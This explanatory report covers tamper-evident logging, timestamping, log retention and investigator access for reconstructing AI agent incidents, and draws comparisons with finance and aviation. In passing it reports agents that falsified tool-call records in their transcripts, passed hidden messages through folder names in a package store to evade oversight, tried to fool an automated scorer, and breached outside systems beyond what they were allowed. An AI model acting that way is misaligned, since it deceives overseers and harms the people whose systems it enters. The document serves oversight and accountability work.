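The bracket shows only when the record was made. The deletion could have happened at 13:20 and been recorded by the host 43 minutes later under a false time, or it could never have happened. The bracket also doesn't show whether the host recorded everything else that happened in that minute. Haber and Stornetta note that if any amount of time can pass before somebody timestamps a document, the timestamp is evidence only against backdating. They suggest making timestamping part of the event, with a telephone switch that cannot process a call without linking information from the previous one. Software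 that passes on an agent's tool calls could similarly run each call only after logging the previous one.

### Catching a dishonest time server

*Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) specifies an experimental protocol that produces evidence against time servers that give the wrong time. A client sends a random number to a server, which signs a reply containing the time and a radius, its stated maximum error in whole seconds. The client then hashes the entire reply with a new random number and sends the hash to the next server. That server's signature covers the hash, which proves that it signed after the first server did.

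For any two replies i and j, received in that order, the times must satisfy

time i − radius i ≤ time j + radius j.

Suppose server A replies 14:03:10 and then server B replies 14:02:50, each with a radius of 1 second. A's reply means the time was at least 14:03:09, but B's later reply means it was at most 14:02:51. The signed replies prove to anyone that at least one server was wrong, but not which one. The client therefore needs at least three servers with different operators.

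It must also query them twice in the same order. If it had asked B first and then A, the times would have gone forwards and looked fine. Only B's second reply, again about 20 seconds behind A's, would have revealed the error.

A log holder could use its latest root hash to compute the number it sends to time servers, so their signed replies also serve as timestamps for the log. Using several servers would make it harder to get a false time from a friendly one. But Ladd and Dansarie caution that a valid reply does not prove its time is correct, and if all the servers are wrong by the same amount, comparing their replies will not reveal the error.

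### Two versions of the same log

A log holder can keep two logs, each with a valid Merkle tree. The host might show the victim a log that includes the deletion and show a regulator one that omits it, and every proof it gave them would be correct. Laurie and colleagues concede that this can defeat their checks. *Agent Flight Recorder*'s tests included ten such split histories. The hash chain and Merkle tree detected none of them, but comparison with root hashes published elsewhere detected all ten.

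The victim and the regulator can discover the deception by comparing root hashes. If both logs have the same number of entries, the root hashes must be identical. If one log is longer, the host must supply a consistency proof showing that it extends the shorter one, which the host cannot do if the histories conflict. If the host signed both root hashes, it will also struggle to blame somebody else.

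This works only if the two parties contact each other, so some systems give the task to witnesses, independent organisations that follow the log. A witness keeps the last root hash it signed. When the log holder presents a new one, the witness checks the consistency proof between the two and signs the new hash only if the log has added entries without changing or removing earlier ones. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, recommends that users check for valid signatures from a minimum number of witnesses, called a quorum, before they trust an inclusion proof.

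The quorum has to be large enough. If there are n witnesses and each version of the log needs q signatures, at least 2q − n witnesses must sign both versions. An honest witness never does so, which means that f dishonest ones cannot support two versions as long as

2q − n > f.

If one of four witnesses is dishonest, a quorum of three is safe because two witnesses would have to sign both versions. A quorum of two is unsafe because the host could show a different version to each half of the group. According to a post on the Sigsum mailing list, the same problem arises if two users rely on entirely different witnesses, because the host can then show each group of witnesses its own tree without anyone noticing.

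Witnesses check that new entries have been added to a log without changing or removing old ones, but they don't check whether the entries are true. Chatbot conversations make it harder to check for changes. *VCT* (2026), a paper on a system for verifiable chatbot transcripts, notes that when a user edits an earlier prompt or regenerates an answer, this creates a second history with the same beginning. The log therefore has to record these branches openly so that investigators can distinguish them from deception.

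### How long a log remains open to rewriting

A log holder can change anything it has written since its last outside commitment without being detected. In the earlier example, the host could have changed the deletion's recorded time by up to ten minutes in either direction at any point before it handed over the log. If it had sent a root hash to an outsider every minute, it would have had to falsify the entry before 14:21, probably before it knew that anyone would investigate.

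Anyone falsifying a timestamp would also have fewer plausible times to choose from. An honest entry stamped 14:25 could not appear in a tree from 14:21. An entry stamped 14:12 but missing from every tree before 14:21 would be nine minutes late, which looks suspicious if the host normally logs events within seconds.

More frequent commitments leave less time to rewrite records but cost more. *Agent Flight Recorder* stores its root hashes on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, so parties to a dispute do not need to have agreed on a witness or timestamp authority in advance. The table gives the paper's estimates for 100,000 events at one event per second. The cheaper network bundles many transactions before settling them on Ethereum.

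| Events per commitment | Longest time open to rewriting | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The estimates combine measurements on a test network with assumed fees, which fluctuate. Agents also work in bursts. In Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July intrusion, they averaged one action every 22 seconds. At that rate, a log committed every 100 events would stay open to rewriting for about 37 minutes at a time, and for much longer when activity slowed. Committing every minute instead would take about 6,500 commitments over the whole 108 hours and cost about $15 on the cheaper network.

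A log holder could also delay a commitment on purpose, so someone has to watch for late ones. The root hashes also have to be preserved outside the log holder's control. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), whose system logs signed descriptions of the tools that language models use, makes its guarantee conditional on this.

### The cost of logging an agent's actions

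Such logs add little delay. *Agent Flight Recorder* took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event. At every hundredth event, it also built a Merkle tree and signed a commitment, which took about 30 milliseconds but could run in the background. *AuditWeave* (2026), which records the steps of AI-assisted work, was 93 times slower than adding entries to an unprotected list. It still handled about 44,600 events a second on one processor core, or one every 22 microseconds, while a language model step typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

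The records also take up little storage. *Agent Flight Recorder* used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. At these rates, recording all 17,613 actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction would have taken 9 megabytes and about 6 seconds of computing time, most of it for the commitments. However, most of the test events were synthetic, and real agents can read and write long files. Storing full prompts and outputs, managing keys and paying people to check the results would probably cost more, but these tests didn't measure those expenses.

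*NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of a complete agent session with a signature, an RFC 3161 timestamp and a Merkle log. If the seal is added only at the end of the session, the record can be rewritten until then. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) presents an open-source hash chain that an AI agent's vendor runs but cannot edit, and that customers can verify. A hash chain protects customers from such edits only if they or someone they trust keeps earlier hashes.

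### Private content

An agent's log may contain passwords, customer data and private conversations, so a company can't publish it as it would a website's certificate. But witnesses and timestamp authorities need only hashes. An outsider could still work out a short entry by hashing likely values, such as "approved" and "denied", and seeing which one matches. Adding a secret random number to the entry before hashing prevents this.

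The log holder can reveal only the entries that investigators need to read. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts each event with its own key, which it derives from a key for the whole batch. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot compute the others. But if a court forces the log holder to hand over the batch key, the whole batch becomes readable.

Privacy rules may also require a company to delete personal data, which seems incompatible with a log that reveals every deletion. *aiAuthZ* computes its chain from hashes of the content, so it can erase the encrypted content after a set period, record the erasure as a new entry and still verify the chain. Investigators can prove afterward that the agent asked for permission and what the system decided, but they cannot read the erased details.

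### False entries

None of these methods can be used to check whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. For example, a hash chain would have preserved the falsified tool calls in the July transcripts without changing them.

The best remedy is to keep the recording software out of the agent's reach. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, a gateway between the agent and its tools records, in separate fields, the action the model proposed, the command that ran and the command's effects. If an agent misreported a command in its transcript, the gateway's record would contradict the transcript.

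The gateway cannot record actions that bypass it, and the log does not show that they are missing. The OpenAI agents in July communicated through folder names in a package store. If the commands that created those folders had passed through a gateway, it would have recorded them but might not have recognised them as messages. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests running the gateway in protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. This would make the gateway harder to bypass, but the paper does not implement it.

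Outside commitments also make comparison with other parties' logs more effective. A company that can edit its log for six weeks can read the victim's published timeline and then invent entries that fit it. If the company has to commit to its log every minute, it must invent any false entries before it knows what the victim recorded, so a false account of a shared event is much more likely to contradict the victim's log.

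## Who keeps the logs and who can combine them

Protecting a log from changes does not help if its holder has deleted it or nobody else may read it. VLBI observatories deal with both problems before they observe. Every station follows a schedule of which source to record and when, uses data formats that astronomers agreed on years ago, and sends its recordings to one correlator. Before an AI incident, by contrast, the developer, the cloud host, the website operator and the victim have each chosen their own log format and deletion date, and no organisation has a standing right to collect all their logs.

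Investigators can still combine such logs if several conditions hold:

- Every party keeps its log until somebody has discovered the incident and asked for it.
- Some entries contain identifiers that also appear in another party's log.
- Each log holder has recorded how far its clocks were from UTC and when software corrected them.
- The original entries still exist, with their original timestamps. If a company converts its times to UTC before handing them over and picks the wrong time zone, investigators need the originals to find the mistake.
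- Log holders can remove personal data and trade secrets without removing times and identifiers, because investigators can't align an entry that lacks both.

### How long logs have to last

Each party has to keep its log for at least as long as it takes to discover the incident, inform the other parties and ask them to stop deleting. If a lab discovers an incident after 60 days and reports it 15 days later, and the cloud host receives a request to preserve its log 10 days after that, the host must have kept the log for at least 85 days. The shortest retention period limits how long the logs can be matched. If the lab keeps its log for 180 days and the host for 30, an event that both recorded is no longer in both logs after 30 days.

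Two cases from 2026 show how long the first steps can take. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Any log of the breach kept for only 30 days would have been deleted by the end of July. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the case took about two months to be detected and reported, a delay the police called unacceptable. The tip had been marked as spam, which many systems delete automatically after a few weeks.

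Anthropic's *Alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents* describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. A search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three of them. Anthropic found the fourth, from January 2026, almost by chance and only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after six months, it would probably have missed the January incident.

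In 2023, intruders used a Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email. In *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company wrote that, because of its retention policies, it had no logs showing how the intruders took the key. Longer retention is feasible, at least for large organisations. In 2021, the White House budget office told federal agencies to keep logs readily searchable for 12 months and in storage for another 18 months.

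### METR and Redwood's access to OpenAI

Outsiders also need permission to read the logs. Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail about the July intrusion or give outside researchers access. Because the access was voluntary, OpenAI could set many of the terms, which Wijk and colleagues describe in their report.

The original plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises, and two further visits brought the total to six days. OpenAI set the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about the agents' actions, reasoning and collaboration. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. The agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July was also out of scope.

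The team could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. It spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI gave the team more data in response to its findings. On 3 August, the researchers proposed a much broader set of records but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps in their report. OpenAI accepted the offer because collecting everything would have taken much longer. Four days later, the team warned in its second draft how incomplete the transcripts were, and OpenAI provided a nearly complete set on 15 August.

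The agreement allowed the team to describe the scope and general terms of its work, and allowed OpenAI to redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited the public report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but the private version had more than 100. OpenAI also removed the details of how the team adjusted its estimated times when an agent's computing environment reset, so outsiders cannot fully repeat the dating of the agents' actions. The report says OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

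Critics object that the investigation was not truly independent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who write that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Other critics argue that investigators have a reason to be lenient, because a company that dislikes a report can refuse access next time. They also consider the period investigated too short, because the agents misbehaved before it began and compromised OpenAI's own systems after it ended.

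Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point about leniency. They knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They accepted the terms because they consider early outside access very valuable and want companies to keep sharing information about such incidents.

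Both sides have a good case. The team showed that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was inadequate and published evidence that agents had falsified their records, so the terms did not prevent unwelcome findings. But both of its main sources came from OpenAI. In VLBI, this would be like examining one station's recordings closely without having the other stations' recordings to compare them with.

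Other agreements have varied, some stricter and some looser. When METR reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of an open-weight model, a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post for OpenAI's approval, according to METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025). Anthropic has granted METR eight weeks for its four incidents, which they can agree to extend. METR will see transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the results. Each of these arrangements still depends on the company's consent because there is no legal duty.

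### What the law requires of AI companies

None of the main AI rules sets a maximum clock error or requires the parties to an incident to share logs with each other. The table compares these rules with those for share trading and air accidents.

| Rules | How long to keep records | Maximum clock error | Who can obtain the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | At least 6 months | None | National authorities, on request |
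| California's frontier AI law | No rule for logs | None | The state receives only a short report |
| White House accord | Standards not yet due | Standards not yet due | Not yet settled |
| EU share trading | 5 years | 100 microseconds to 1 second | National regulators |
| US share trading | At least 5 years | 50 milliseconds for most brokers' clocks | Regulators, through a central database |
| Air accidents | Until investigators release them | 30 seconds for most air traffic control clocks | The investigating authority |

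The EU's AI Act has the most detailed logging rules. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or border control, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The Act requires logs to include times only for remote biometric identification, where they must show the start and end of each use. It sets no accuracy requirement for those times.

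Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody died and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance on these reports (A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*).

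Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general application date did not change, except for provisions with their own dates. Article 73 is outside the chapter with the logging rules, so it seems to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the rules defining them apply.

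Even then, these articles would probably not have covered the July agents. Security testing is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a product's release. Since August 2025, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have separately had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, but that requirement does not set a retention period for agents' logs.

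A 2024 EU cybersecurity regulation comes closer to what investigators need. It requires cloud providers, data centres and similar businesses to synchronise their systems' clocks, as far as feasible, so that they can correlate logs from different systems. But it sets no maximum clock error, and it is intended for comparing logs within one company.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, but it does not have to include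 logs or the time of day.

Three of the law's four types of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, none of which occurred in July. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the agents' attempts to fool an automated scorer meet that test.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The standards could cover log retention and clocks, but an auditor hired by one company would still have no right to another company's logs.

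Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report safety incidents and security breaches to the Commerce Department, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The proposed FRONTIER Act would also cover incidents that harm nobody. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, lists unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), deception of the developer and loss of control as triggers for reporting. Earlier reports would give other log holders more time to save their records if the authorities passed the warning on.

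### Clock rules in finance

Regulators of share trading have a similar problem, because an order can pass through several firms within milliseconds. An EU standard that took effect in January 2018 limited clock errors to 100 microseconds for high-frequency traders, 1 millisecond for most other automated trading and 1 second for trading by voice. It also required firms to identify the exact point in their systems where software applies the timestamp and show that this point stays the same. This helps keep the equivalent of VLBI's instrumental delay constant.

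In the United States, brokers must keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the time maintained by NIST. FINRA, which regulates brokers, requires them to log each synchronisation, note when a clock drifts too far and keep these records for at least five years. Incident investigators could use such a log much as a VLBI correlator uses the stations' GPS comparisons. Under the ordering rule, they could tell which of two events logged by different brokers came first if the timestamps are more than 100 milliseconds apart. That is too coarse to order the actions of two trading programs racing each other, but good enough for most questions about an AI agent that acts every few seconds.

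US regulators also have something like a correlator. After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, they took almost five months to publish their full account. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges to create the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database of orders and trades. Brokers report each day's events by the next morning, with identifiers that link the stages of an order across firms.

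Collecting so much data in one place is risky. In 2025, the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report most individual customers' names, addresses and birth years to the database, partly because of the danger of a breach. A similar database of every AI agent's actions would be far more sensitive, because prompts and outputs can contain almost anything. Mandatory reporting would also be hard to enforce, because regulators license brokers and exchanges but not every website an AI agent can visit.

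### Air accident investigation

Air accidents are unplanned too, but investigators have the legal power to collect the records afterwards. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the country where an accident happened normally leads the investigation. That country's chief investigator controls the wreckage and has access to the flight recorders and air traffic control records. In the United States, the operator must preserve the wreckage and all recordings until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody of them or releases them.

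The investigators then align the records by shared events. When a pilot presses the button to transmit, the flight data recorder registers it, the cockpit voice recorder captures the words, and air traffic control records them too, timed by its own clock. International rules allow most air traffic control clocks to be up to 30 seconds off, so a precise timeline depends far more on having all the recordings than on accurate clocks.

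Aviation recordings can also be lost before investigators retrieve them. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit voice recorder held only two hours of sound and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the audio of the accident. Later that year, Congress required recorders that hold 25 hours.

Companies and governments involved in an accident have less control over the report than OpenAI had over METR's. Annex 13 gives the other countries that took part in the investigation 60 days to comment on the draft. The investigating country then either amends the report or, if the commenting country wishes, attaches that country's comments, but it does not have to delete a finding. In return, the records have some protection. US law generally bars the NTSB from publishing cockpit sound recordings and prevents people from using its reports as evidence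 in lawsuits for damages. A company risks less by cooperating if its records can't easily be used against it in court.

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a similar body for AI, with the power to demand documents and testimony. In the article that Common Dreams quotes, they propose that it investigate only after clearly defined triggers, limit its inquiry to the incident and protect certain confidential information. DiMolfetta (2026) reports on a bill introduced in November that takes up part of the idea, in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. Any such board would need the power to compel evidence. The government's earlier Cyber Safety Review Board could not issue subpoenas, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies.

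Even a strong national body would have trouble obtaining logs from abroad. After Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, experts in France could not read its recorders for more than six months, even though an international treaty covers air accident investigations. No equivalent treaty covers AI incidents, and an agent can use servers in several countries within a minute.

### Common log formats and agent identifiers

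Shared formats would make the logs easier to combine once investigators have them. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define standard names for the agent, the conversation and the tool call in a log entry. International standards bodies have been drafting ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for logging by AI systems. Neither ensures that two companies record the same identifier for the same request.

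Trace Context, a web standard from 2020, addresses that problem. The program that starts a task creates a random number, and each service passes it on with its requests. If the lab, the host and a package service all log the number, investigators can match their entries without comparing timestamps. But the standard lets a service replace the number, and companies may do this for outside requests because they have no reason to trust numbers they didn't create. The link between two companies' logs is then lost unless the service records both numbers.

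A request number also does not identify the sender. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, so that other parties can tell two copies of the same model apart. In February 2026, NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents that includes work on agent identity. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, are working on Web Bot Auth, a method in which an agent's operator signs its web requests with a cryptographic key. A website can check the signature and store it with the request.

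The signature would also help to compare clocks, because it includes the time the sender created it, in whole seconds. Suppose a website receives a request at 14:03:12 on its own clock, and the signature gives 14:03:07. The request cannot have arrived before the sender signed it, so the website's clock is at most 5 seconds ahead of the sender's. Investigators can calculate this limit from the website's log alone, even if the developer has deleted its own log.

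An agent could hide by leaving out the signature or using somebody else's key. Developers could prevent this by having a gateway sign every outgoing request, but a gateway at OpenAI would not have signed the requests that the July agents sent to Hugging Face from the Modal-hosted sandbox.
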